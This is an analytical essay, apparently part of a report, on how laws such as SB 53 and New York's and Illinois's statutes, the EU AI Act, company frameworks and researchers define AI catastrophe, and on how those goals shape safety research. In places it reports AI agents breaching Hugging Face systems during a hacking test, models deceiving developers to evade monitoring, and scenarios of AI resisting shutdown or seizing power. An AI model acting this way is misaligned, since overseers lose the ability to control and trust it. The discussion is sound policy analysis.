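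In September 2026, during a wave of warnings from AI companies' own employees and executives, a polling company surveyed about 2,100 American adults for Politico on whether AI might destroy humanity. Kommersant reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to the headline figure of 63% who see a real risk, but those who called it moderate might have meant a 2% chance or a 40% chance. On the clearer question of policy, 48% supported a pause in developing advanced AI, while 31% wanted to continue. Both results reflect opinion in an alarming week, and one poll can't show how long it will last.

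### The dispute over p(doom)

Shendruk objects that p(doom) sounds scientific although no data support it, and that it distracts from what is really going on. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from millions of earlier drivers, but there is no comparable record of civilisations that built superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so they can't check whether an estimate of 10% should have been 1%.

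AI Impacts defends such guesses by arguing that every policy already depends on one. A government that lets companies proceed as fast as they like is assuming that the danger is small, even if it never writes down a number. Grace also argues that the surveys disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Because that claim is about what researchers think, their answers can refute it even if all their estimates are badly wrong.

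That defence is persuasive for surveys, but it doesn't justify treating 10% as a measured input to a calculation. In the basic timing model, an estimate of 50% leads to a delay of years and an estimate of 5% can mean launching at once, and changing the question can easily move people's answers by that much. People who use such numbers can at least make them comparable by naming the event, the period and the precautions they assume. Christiano did most of this in 2023, and his list is much more informative than a single p(doom) would have been.

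More answers don't necessarily add independent evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, and letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. These answers shouldn't be counted as 241 new opinions, because the models are probably repeating published surveys from their training data. Human experts also read those surveys and each other's estimates, so some of their agreement may come from repetition too.

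## Thresholds for catastrophe in laws, company policies and public statements

Legislators and companies have less freedom than survey respondents to leave "extremely bad" vague, because somebody eventually has to decide whether a rule applies. They therefore tend to define catastrophe by things that people can count. Their definitions are good evidence of what institutions will commit to in writing, but weaker evidence of what the people who wrote them fear most.

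### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

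- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily get elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It doesn't mention extinction, and an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody can qualify.

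The number 50 emerged during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 victims, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original bill also used 100, under the name "critical harm", according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced this with California's definition. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states cut the number of victims by about half but kept the billion-dollar threshold.

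Illinois followed in July 2026. The New York State Senate's amended bill (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same thresholds, list of conduct and exclusions as SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions virtually identical. The later two laws borrowed heavily from the first, so the match is weak evidence that legislators in three states independently settled on 50 victims.

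The two halves of the threshold, 50 victims and $1 billion, are roughly consistent. Dividing the dollar figure by the number of victims gives $20 million each, about twice the $10 million at which the US government values preventing a death.

Crossing the threshold doesn't make a model illegal. The laws cover developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but they choose which capabilities count as dangerous. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, which start in 2028.

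The laws set a much lower threshold for reporting a "critical safety incident". Developers must report even one injury if it results from a loss of control of the model, or from somebody stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. California gives developers 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

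The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four such risks: weapons of the kinds in SB 53, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the code also lists features that can help identify a systemic risk, such as high speed, cascading effects and harm that is hard to reverse. This definition gives regulators more room to act, but it makes their decisions harder for companies to predict.

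### What companies count as severe

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, the threshold is 40 times California's for victims and 200 times California's for damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

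OpenAI uses a second definition for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The document also gives the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and states that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. In announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) described the older one as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. A reader could therefore accurately cite either framework's threshold, or the mission, to explain what OpenAI is trying to prevent.

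The harm a model will do can't be counted before its release, so in practice OpenAI tests what the model can do. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the company rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In November, the company gave the same rating to a model built for security research and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. "Critical" is therefore a level of capability at which OpenAI demands stronger safeguards, and a model can reach it without having harmed anyone and still be released.

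Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and counted only harm that an AI model directly caused. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no extra precautions. It gives no number for deaths or damage.

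| Text | People harmed | Damage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident, and one of three kinds of model conduct |
| EU AI Act | No number | No number | Significant impact that can spread at scale |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident |
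| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Five criteria for tracking a capability |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | A model directly causes the harm |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | No number | No number | Model reaches a critical capability level |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Several million killed | No number | Severe disruption of the global order also counts |

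The definition in the last row comes from research. If "several million" means three million, its threshold in deaths is about 60,000 times the state laws' threshold in victims. When a legislator and a researcher both say they want to prevent AI catastrophes, the legislator may mean events on the scale of a train crash and the researcher events on the scale of a world war.

### Public statements

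It is easier to name a feared outcome in a public statement, because the signatories don't have to apply it to particular cases. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement specified the outcome, extinction, but it didn't commit anyone to reducing the risk by a particular amount, and a signatory could go on building more powerful models the next day without contradicting it.

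An October 2025 statement made the more definite demand that developing superintelligence be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its preamble gives a wider range of reasons, including economic obsolescence and disempowerment, loss of freedom and control, and extinction. People who disagree about which of these is worst can all sign, because the same ban would address them all. Because the statement also requires public support, safety alone would not be enough to lift the ban. This fits Häggström's view that nobody should take this risk on humanity's behalf without its consent.

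Outsiders can also compare a company's public statements with its actions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it paces the development and release of its models. It says it has paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These delays show that the standards can slow the company down, but not whether it is trying to avoid 50 deaths, thousands or the end of humanity, since the same delay might help with all three.

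### Three scenarios

Three scenarios make the definitions easier to compare. In the first, an AI-assisted cyberattack cuts the power to several hospitals and 60 patients die. In the second, people gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, with no single incident. In the third, a small group uses AI to gain permanent control of a country without breaking any law.

| Text | Cyberattack kills 60 | Gradual disempowerment | Lawful, permanent concentration of power |
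|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Only if the AI acted without meaningful oversight or evaded control | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably | Possibly, under the Act's broad definition | Possibly, especially if it involves manipulation |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes | No | Only if it involves manipulation |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No, though the model might fail a capability test | Probably not | No |
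| Research definition | No | Yes, if it severely disrupts the global order | Yes, if it severely disrupts the global order |
| 2023 statement | No | Only if it ends in extinction | No |
| 2025 statement | No | Yes, if it comes from superintelligence | Yes, if it comes from superintelligence |

The state laws might not cover the cyberattack, even though its 60 deaths exceed their threshold of 50. Their definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose criminals choose the hospitals, read the model's output and approve each step. The model hasn't helped with a weapon on the list, acted unsupervised or evaded its user's control, so on a plain reading the attack falls outside the definition. If the criminals had typed one instruction and left the model to run unattended, the attack would probably fall inside it. A court would have to decide how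 much attention amounts to "meaningful" oversight, and perhaps also whether attacks on six hospitals over six days are one incident or six.

OpenAI's governance framework avoids this gap by including the risk that a model lowers the barriers for malicious actors, whether or not they supervise the model, probably because the company also wrote the document to satisfy the EU code. An attack that kills 60 people falls far short of the "thousands" in the *Preparedness Framework*, and would count only if it also did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. However, a model that could do this might well reach one of the framework's capability levels first, and the company would then already have strengthened its safeguards.

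Gradual disempowerment falls outside the state laws, however many people eventually suffer, because there is no single incident. If each system does what its owner wants, no model has evaded control either. OpenAI's governance framework describes loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In this scenario, people could still shut down any one model, but they couldn't shut down an economy that depends on all of them.

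Gradual disempowerment poses a different problem for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The company tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Gradual disempowerment could be irreversible, so being slow doesn't rule it out. But if people stay well off while they lose influence, there may be no deaths or economic damage, and so no severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Even if people became poor, the danger would be hard to measure by testing one model before its release, since it comes from what millions of firms and voters do afterwards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does count gradual loss of control as catastrophic, and says that AI companies' tests typically deal with weapons,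 cyberattacks and sudden loss of control.

EU regulators could argue that gradual disempowerment harms "society as a whole" and is hard to reverse. But they would have to show that the risk is specific to the most capable models, and gradual disempowerment isn't one of the four risks that the code names. So the broad wording makes action possible but not certain.

Lawful concentration of power is the hardest case. Suppose an elected government uses powers granted by the legislature to replace most of its soldiers and officials with AI systems, until no later government can remove it. Nobody has committed a crime or been hurt. If this is the US federal government, the state laws don't cover the case, because they explicitly exclude its lawful activity. The exclusion probably has more to do with what a state can regulate than with any belief that federal tyranny would be harmless, so it is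 poor evidence of what legislators consider catastrophic.

Manipulation is one route to such power that companies could test for. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, for example to help swing an election (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A year later, OpenAI's governance framework listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, including campaigns that undermine democratic processes. The EU code seems to have led OpenAI to list a risk it had stopped testing for. OpenAI's practice has changed less than its written policy, because the company calls its approach exploratory and still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The manipulation category also wouldn't cover a group that gained power without deceiving anybody.

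The two statements have the opposite weakness. The 2025 statement mentions lost freedom and disempowerment, but it creates no duty that a court could enforce, and it wouldn't apply to a takeover that used weaker AI.

### The case for counting

A rule based on 50 victims or a billion dollars is easier to apply than one based on humanity's potential. Lawyers may dispute who caused a death, but they have long experience with such disputes, whereas no court has ever had to estimate the value of humanity's long-term future. A rule that required such an estimate would also be easy to evade, because a company could always hire an expert who expected the future to go well.

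SB 53 reflects this preference for simple tests. California's technology department must review each year which models and developers the law covers. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complex the question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of operations does well on all three criteria, while a count of victims does less well because it concerns harm that hasn't happened yet. Counting victims still gives the people assessing a risk the same event to consider.

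A threshold of more than 50 deaths also covers the largest disasters of the same kind, such as an AI escaping its developer and killing eight billion people. A company that honestly manages the smaller risk therefore has to think about the larger one too. Raising the threshold to several million deaths would only remove smaller disasters from the law, and those provide most of the chances to learn.

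Small harms may also be early warnings. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state House, defended it with examples such as an AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). He compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which people kept using while governments built safeguards. The comparison works if small AI accidents come before large ones, but it works poorly for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, because there may be no small accident to learn from.

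The best recent evidence that people learn from smaller failures comes from an incident that no death threshold would have included. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In its November post, OpenAI says the incident showed that it can't rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from outside systems) alone, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The incident also suggests that the low bar for reporting incidents may be more useful than the 50-victim definition, since most warnings will come before anyone has died.

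Even the reporting rules have gaps. If a model escaped its test environment without hurting anyone, the state laws would probably require the developer to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to defeat its controls, or if the damage was enormous. An escape that needed no deception, because somebody had left a connection open, might not have to be reported.

### The case against

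OpenAI gives the strongest reason for a higher threshold. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 60 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 for the first and 8,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000 for the second, without counting future generations. A threshold that both accidents exceed gives a company no reason to spend more on preventing the second. The state laws might even lead companies to focus on the first, because they cover only "material" risks, and a lawyer could easily conclude that a one-in-a-million risk isn't material.

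A company can rank risks for itself beyond the legal minimum, as OpenAI does by keeping two frameworks. But its staff have limited time, and the law attaches penalties only to the lower threshold. If compliance takes most of that time, a company could follow every rule and do less about extinction than before. There is no good evidence yet on whether this is happening. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin a year later.

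The other objection is that what some people fear most may never cross these thresholds. Accidents might warn us about an AI that escapes, but people could slowly lose control while living comfortably, or a ruler could gain power through a series of lawful appointments, without a single accident with 50 victims. Lowering the threshold from 50 to five, or to one, would make no difference in either case.

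Those futures have early signs that people could count. A government could track the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of official decisions that a human reviews, or how many people would have to refuse orders for a coup to fail. None of these measures catastrophe itself, and each could change for harmless reasons. Workers' share of income, for example, might fall because everybody owns stock and works less. These signs would therefore be better triggers for a duty to report or investigate than for a ban or a fine. They would also be easy to game, since an official could meet a review requirement by approving a thousand decisions a day without reading them.

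Legislators will have some chances to add such measures. California's yearly review covers the definitions of models and developers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in yearly reports from 2028, and Illinois's can do the same from 2029. Either regulator could propose requiring reports on slow or lawful losses of control while keeping the 50-victim threshold, which would remain useful for the sudden disasters it was written for.

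## How the stated goal changes research priorities: cases from AI safety

Two researchers who both want to prevent an AI catastrophe can choose to work on very different things. In *AI Safety "Success Stories"*, Wei Dai suggests finding out what researchers mean by success by asking them for a scenario in which their own work helps things turn out well.

### Five success stories

Wei Dai describes five scenarios that he has heard over the years:

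- Sovereign singleton: a superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
- Pivotal tool: people use a powerful AI for one limited but decisive act, after which it waits for instructions.
- Corrigible contender: an AI that acts on its users' short-term preferences competes for influence with other AI systems, some of which may be hostile.
- Interim quality-of-life improver: world powers restrict advanced AI while researchers work out how to build it safely, and people meanwhile use weaker AI to cure diseases and solve other urgent problems.
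- Research assistant: a project that is slightly ahead uses AI to speed up its research and get further ahead.

He rates what each story would require:

| Story | Difficulty of the safety problems | Lead over rival AI needed | Can the AI be less capable for the sake of safety? | Strong global coordination needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Very high | High | Yes | No |
| Pivotal tool | Medium | High | Yes | No |
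| Corrigible contender | High | None | No | No |
| Quality-of-life improver | Low | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Low | Low | Some | No |

The ratings are his own guesses, and a reader disputed some of the others in his table, but they help explain why researchers value different results. A method that made AI much safer but half as fast would seem very valuable to someone who expects one project to get far ahead of everyone else, because a slow AI with no rivals would still be in charge. It may seem nearly useless to someone who expects many AI systems to compete for decades, since the safe ones would keep losing to the fast ones. The quality-of-life story depends least on AI researchers and most on diplomats.

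Wei Dai admits that he doesn't understand how the pivotal tool story is supposed to continue after the decisive act. Fully solving alignment might take years or decades, and in the meantime somebody would have to keep the world safe while holding an extremely powerful AI that obeys commands. The forum question *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?* criticises his framework more broadly, for mostly describing what kind of AI people end up with rather than how civilisation gets there.

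### Ending the acute risk period

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted to end the acute risk period, the time during which somebody could destroy the world with AI. This goal is close to the one in the pivotal tool story. They expected that once one group could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), many others soon could too, because software is easy to copy. One defender of their view expected that ordinary people would eventually be able to train a world-destroying AI on a home computer.

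This goal leads to an unusual definition of safety. Soares counts an AGI as safe if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That is a high risk, but he thinks anyone who could reduce it from near certainty to 50% could probably reduce it much further. He also requires the AGI to be powerful enough to end the acute risk period.

Under this goal, researchers must choose a task that would stop dangerous AI from spreading, such as building digital copies of human minds that can think very fast. They must then make an AI that can do the task and ensure that it does nothing else. Making chatbots less biased helps only if the same methods would also work on that AI.

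Critics in a forum discussion doubted that any single dramatic act was needed, because governments and large companies will probably have stronger AI than individuals and might be able to contain a dangerous system after somebody builds it. One critic preferred to think of safety as a continuing process with many layers. Others dislike the idea of a small group making such a decision for everyone. The defender compared this to firefighters putting out a fire without first holding a vote. That comparison is weaker than it looks because people can see that a building is on fire, while experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

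In 2024, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Duleba (2024) states in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective is to convince major powers to shut down that development worldwide. In a comment under a forum post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team said that MIRI had set up a technical governance team and was doing much less alignment research than before.

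This is the clearest record of a group changing its work, though its goal had hardly changed. The group still wanted to get humanity safely past the period in which AI could destroy it, but had revised its estimate of which route might succeed. The defender of the earlier plan had considered an indefinite worldwide limit on AI, enforced without the help of advanced AI, and thought it seemed impossible.

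Even the new aim leaves important choices open. In a discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a reader asked how to divide effort between campaigning for a halt and speeding up ways to enhance human minds, such as uploading them to computers. The answer depends on what the halt is for, because if people need to become smarter before they can build AI safely, a halt without progress on enhancement only postpones the problem.

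### Safe help from superintelligence

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets the more modest goal of avoiding a loss of control and getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. In a loss of control, AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, for example by lying about their motives or resisting shutdown, until they dominate the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. This could happen even if many of the systems were fighting each other.

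In Carlsmith's terms, people can avoid the alignment problem by not building superintelligent agents. They can handle it by building such agents but using them only where it is safe, perhaps for mathematics. They solve it if they build the agents, can safely get them to do most of the useful things they are capable of, and never lose control. Carlsmith calls safety without the benefits a "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if necessary.

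He concentrates on solving the problem because companies may build these agents soon, even if it would be wiser not to, and because many of the same techniques would help people handle it. He most wants AI to help with the transition to advanced AI, such as by designing the next generation of systems, reducing other risks and making wise decisions. An AI that could cure cancer but couldn't help make its successor safe would not provide the main benefit he wants.

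An AI that ran the world without supervision might need what Carlsmith calls complete alignment: fully sharing the values we would hold after unlimited reflection. A safe assistant doesn't need this, because its developers can restrict what it is able to do, train it to follow rules such as not lying, and keep the ability to correct it or shut it down. They can therefore make progress without first agreeing on what a perfect world would look like.

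But someone could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense and the future could still go badly. One company might have a safe superintelligence while another company's rogue AI was about to take over. A totalitarian regime might use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to rule forever. That would satisfy both of his conditions, because he requires only that some humans have access to the benefits. He also doesn't count a voluntary transfer of power to AI as a loss of control, so the comfortable future under AI rule could be a success or a failure, depending on whether humans gave the AI systems power or the systems seized it.

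Carlsmith acknowledges these gaps. He calls safe help an intermediate goal and thinks it isn't our job to solve the whole future in advance. He also says he leaves out stabilising the world partly to keep his essays focused on technical questions, so the goal and the kind of work he wanted to discuss influenced each other. His approach makes sense if the people who get superintelligent help have enough time and good enough motives to use it on the problems he sets aside.

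Research priorities also depend on whose interests count. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might well matter morally, and that if they do, nearly all the techniques he discusses raise disturbing questions. Developers would be confining, watching, altering and deleting unpaid workers with no rights. Someone who includes AI systems among those to be saved might still support this research, but would have to take into account the harm it does to them.

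### Power as the danger

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that researchers worry too much about keeping control of artificial superintelligence (ASI). Nielsen thinks the danger is the power it confers, whether a machine or a human uses that power. He imagines a doomsday cultist asking an ASI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse, but the cultist would need to find only one that complied. Nielsen cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues retrained an openly available model for a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

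If there is a cheap recipe for ruin, it may not matter that nearly every developer is careful. Nielsen therefore thinks safety depends on a system's environment as well as on the system itself. He compares the problem to fire, which nobody could make safe by designing a safer match. By one estimate he quotes, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

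He even argues that much alignment research has made things worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very popular product, which helped set off a race to build more powerful AI. Nielsen calls this kind of work market-supplied safety, because companies will pay for it anyway to please their customers, governments and the press.

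He advises working on what the market doesn't supply, including governance, a pause or slowdown, and defences against dangerous technology. He suggests asking whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society. He admits that he can't see a complete path to success, and that even people working on governance will increasingly rely on AI, which strengthens the companies that sell it.

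The history of RLHF supports part of this argument, because it shows that a safety technique can make AI easier to sell. It doesn't show how much slower the race would have been without RLHF, since companies might have found another way to make chatbots polite. Better alignment techniques might also shorten delays. If a company held back a model because it wasn't safe enough, a technique that fixed the problem would give the company less reason to wait.

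Nielsen agrees that we will need aligned systems if anyone builds ASI. He disagrees with alignment researchers about where one more person would do the most good, which depends on what companies will fund. A company quickly loses customers if its chatbot insults them. It has much less commercial reason to fix a model that would behave perfectly for ten years and then seize power, so even a booming industry could neglect research on that problem.

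Another objection, from Nielsen's colleague Steve Byrnes, was that if one ASI ends up dominating the world, whether it is aligned matters more than anything else. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that plenty of people are likely to work on it. He added that the focus on alignment has probably brought such an ASI closer, while making it less likely that a single system would dominate.

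### Work on the quality of the future

Forethought holds that a world that avoids both rogue AI and engineered viruses may still have lost most of its potential. This view leads to work that focuses less on AI systems and more on the people and institutions that will use them. MacAskill suggests encouraging reflective values and improving decisions about who governs space and what rights digital beings have.

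The link between goal and work is weaker here than in the other cases. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) concedes that the whole case depends on whether there are convincing things to do, and that its proposed actions have not been deeply vetted. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical post, gives examples of how such work could backfire. A space treaty signed now might block a better one that superintelligence would have helped us write. Protecting democracy could also lose a lot of value if democratic countries then settled space too soon.

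Researchers can test whether a model disobeys its instructions, but nobody will be able to check in 2030 whether a treaty has improved life in the year 3000, which makes reversible measures more attractive. A treaty that expires after twenty years unless countries renew it might prevent an early grab for resources without binding people who will know more than we do. But it would have less effect on the far future, and influencing the far future was the reason for working on the treaty.

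### What belongs in the field

Many funders and conferences decide whether a project counts as AI safety rather than choosing among these goals directly, so the definition of the field can determine which goals get money and attention.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field of AI safety to include all work on reducing harm from AI. They reject a definition that covers only catastrophes from future systems. They also reject one that treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding and reducing hazards in things like aircraft and power plants. The engineering definition would exclude most research on regulation and most philosophical work on why AI might seek power.

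Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the catastrophic definition partly because different harms can have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because it learned from text containing both, so researchers who study one problem may find something useful for the other. They also worry that the definition could lead to gatekeeping. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a current model, but if only one claims that its results will carry over to more powerful systems, only that team is doing AI safety under the catastrophic definition. The people most likely to make this claim are those who already accept the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate teams for ethics and safety.

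The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* covers research on how AI could permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, and technical research that could help reduce that risk to extremely low levels. Work on preventing self-driving car crashes, preventing racial discrimination by systems that predict reoffending, or making AI generally more competent doesn't automatically count. A researcher can still include any of these with a coherent plan for applying the results to existential risk.

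Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad definition of AI safety need not lead to the neglect of catastrophes. Research on preventing them would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. But this assumes that people can tell how much harm each project prevents. A funder can count car crashes, while estimates of extinction risk vary enormously, so a cautious committee might keep choosing projects with visible results. A separate budget for existential risk protects against that, but it brings back the gatekeeping. The word "harm" also leaves open whether future people are harmed if they never exist, and the value of preventing extinction depends heavily on the answer.

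Neither definition covers everything that the four cases recommend. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude from AI safety both research on using AI to help people flourish and much work on who may legitimately hold power, so part of Forethought's programme wouldn't count. The Future of Life Institute's definition leaves out negotiating a treaty, which is MIRI's main hope. These omissions are harmless as long as funders remember that work outside the field can also help save the world.

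### How a vague goal can misdirect work

If "making AI safe" can mean several things, researchers may drift towards whatever they can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical work on AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and that such work is much easier to do and assess, which is a good reason to do a lot of it. But Nielsen compares alignment researchers to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms help at first, but if the swimmer forgets about the Olympics and only tries to lift heavier weights, their swimming eventually gets worse. The preference for experiments on current models is easy to document, but whether it has pulled researchers away from better work is debatable, because nobody knows what they would have done with a clearer goal.

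People can also use the same word, such as "alignment", but want different things. One reader complained that OpenAI had described InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, as a result of alignment research, although it seemed to do nothing to reduce existential risk. The reader also thought that if you asked random AI researchers to aim for the best long-term outcomes, some would take this to mean building a technological utopia as fast as possible, and others would try to stop image software from making racist mistakes.

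There is fairly good evidence for this kind of disagreement, including the 2021 survey of which AI disasters researchers consider likely. It is harder to show that the confusion changed anyone's work. A funder could test this by giving groups of reviewers the same proposals but different definitions of success, then comparing the projects they choose.

A vague goal also makes it easy to present progress in capability as progress in safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini briefly mention "safety-washing", in which companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study, examined a related problem with safety benchmarks and found that language models' scores on many of them rose closely with the models' overall capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and report that safety had improved.

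The improvement might still be real, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But if the score would have risen anyway, it is weak evidence of whether safety research is working, and the money might do more good on problems that don't shrink as models grow. We also can't conclude from a correlation across models that safety researchers caused the gains in capability, so it doesn't confirm Nielsen's claim about RLHF.

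Whether capability work can count as safety work depends on which success story one accepts. In the research assistant story, a careful project may use AI to speed up its own capability research, or to earn money for more computers, because a longer lead gives it time to be careful. Nielsen would regard the same project as part of the danger. A rule like the Future of Life Institute's, which excludes work on general competence unless there is a plan for reducing existential risk, doesn't fully settle the dispute, because people who believe in the research assistant story have such a plan.

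### When vagueness helps

People with different aims can often work together if they don't have to agree on which aim matters most. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, for example, lists several dangers without ranking them. If it had named the worst one, fewer people would probably have signed it, and its demand would have been the same.

The next task may also be the same whatever the final goal is. One participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's post thought the field was so young that most technical work could contribute to most of the success stories. Another replied that a lot of research seems to have a particular success story behind it. For example, work on safe "oracles", which only answer questions, mainly makes sense for people who hope to use an oracle as a pivotal tool. Someone writing a summary for an alignment newsletter was less optimistic, and guessed that most research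 would help only minimally in the long run. They therefore saw value in asking exactly where each approach would help.

The table tests the claim that everyone should be doing the same things for now. The scores are illustrative judgements of how much each project would contribute if it succeeded, from 3 (a very large contribution) to 0 (almost none), with −1 for a project that does some harm.

| Project | End the acute risk period | Avoid loss of control and gain superintelligent help | Keep ruinous power out of everyone's hands | Reach a near-best future |
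|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| A negotiated halt | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards against seizures of power | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Institutions for deliberation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Alignment research gets a 3 in the second column because it is most of what Carlsmith's goal requires, and a −1 in the third because Nielsen thinks it speeds up ASI. Safeguards against seizures of power get a 0 in the second column because a dictator with an obedient superintelligence hasn't lost control of it.

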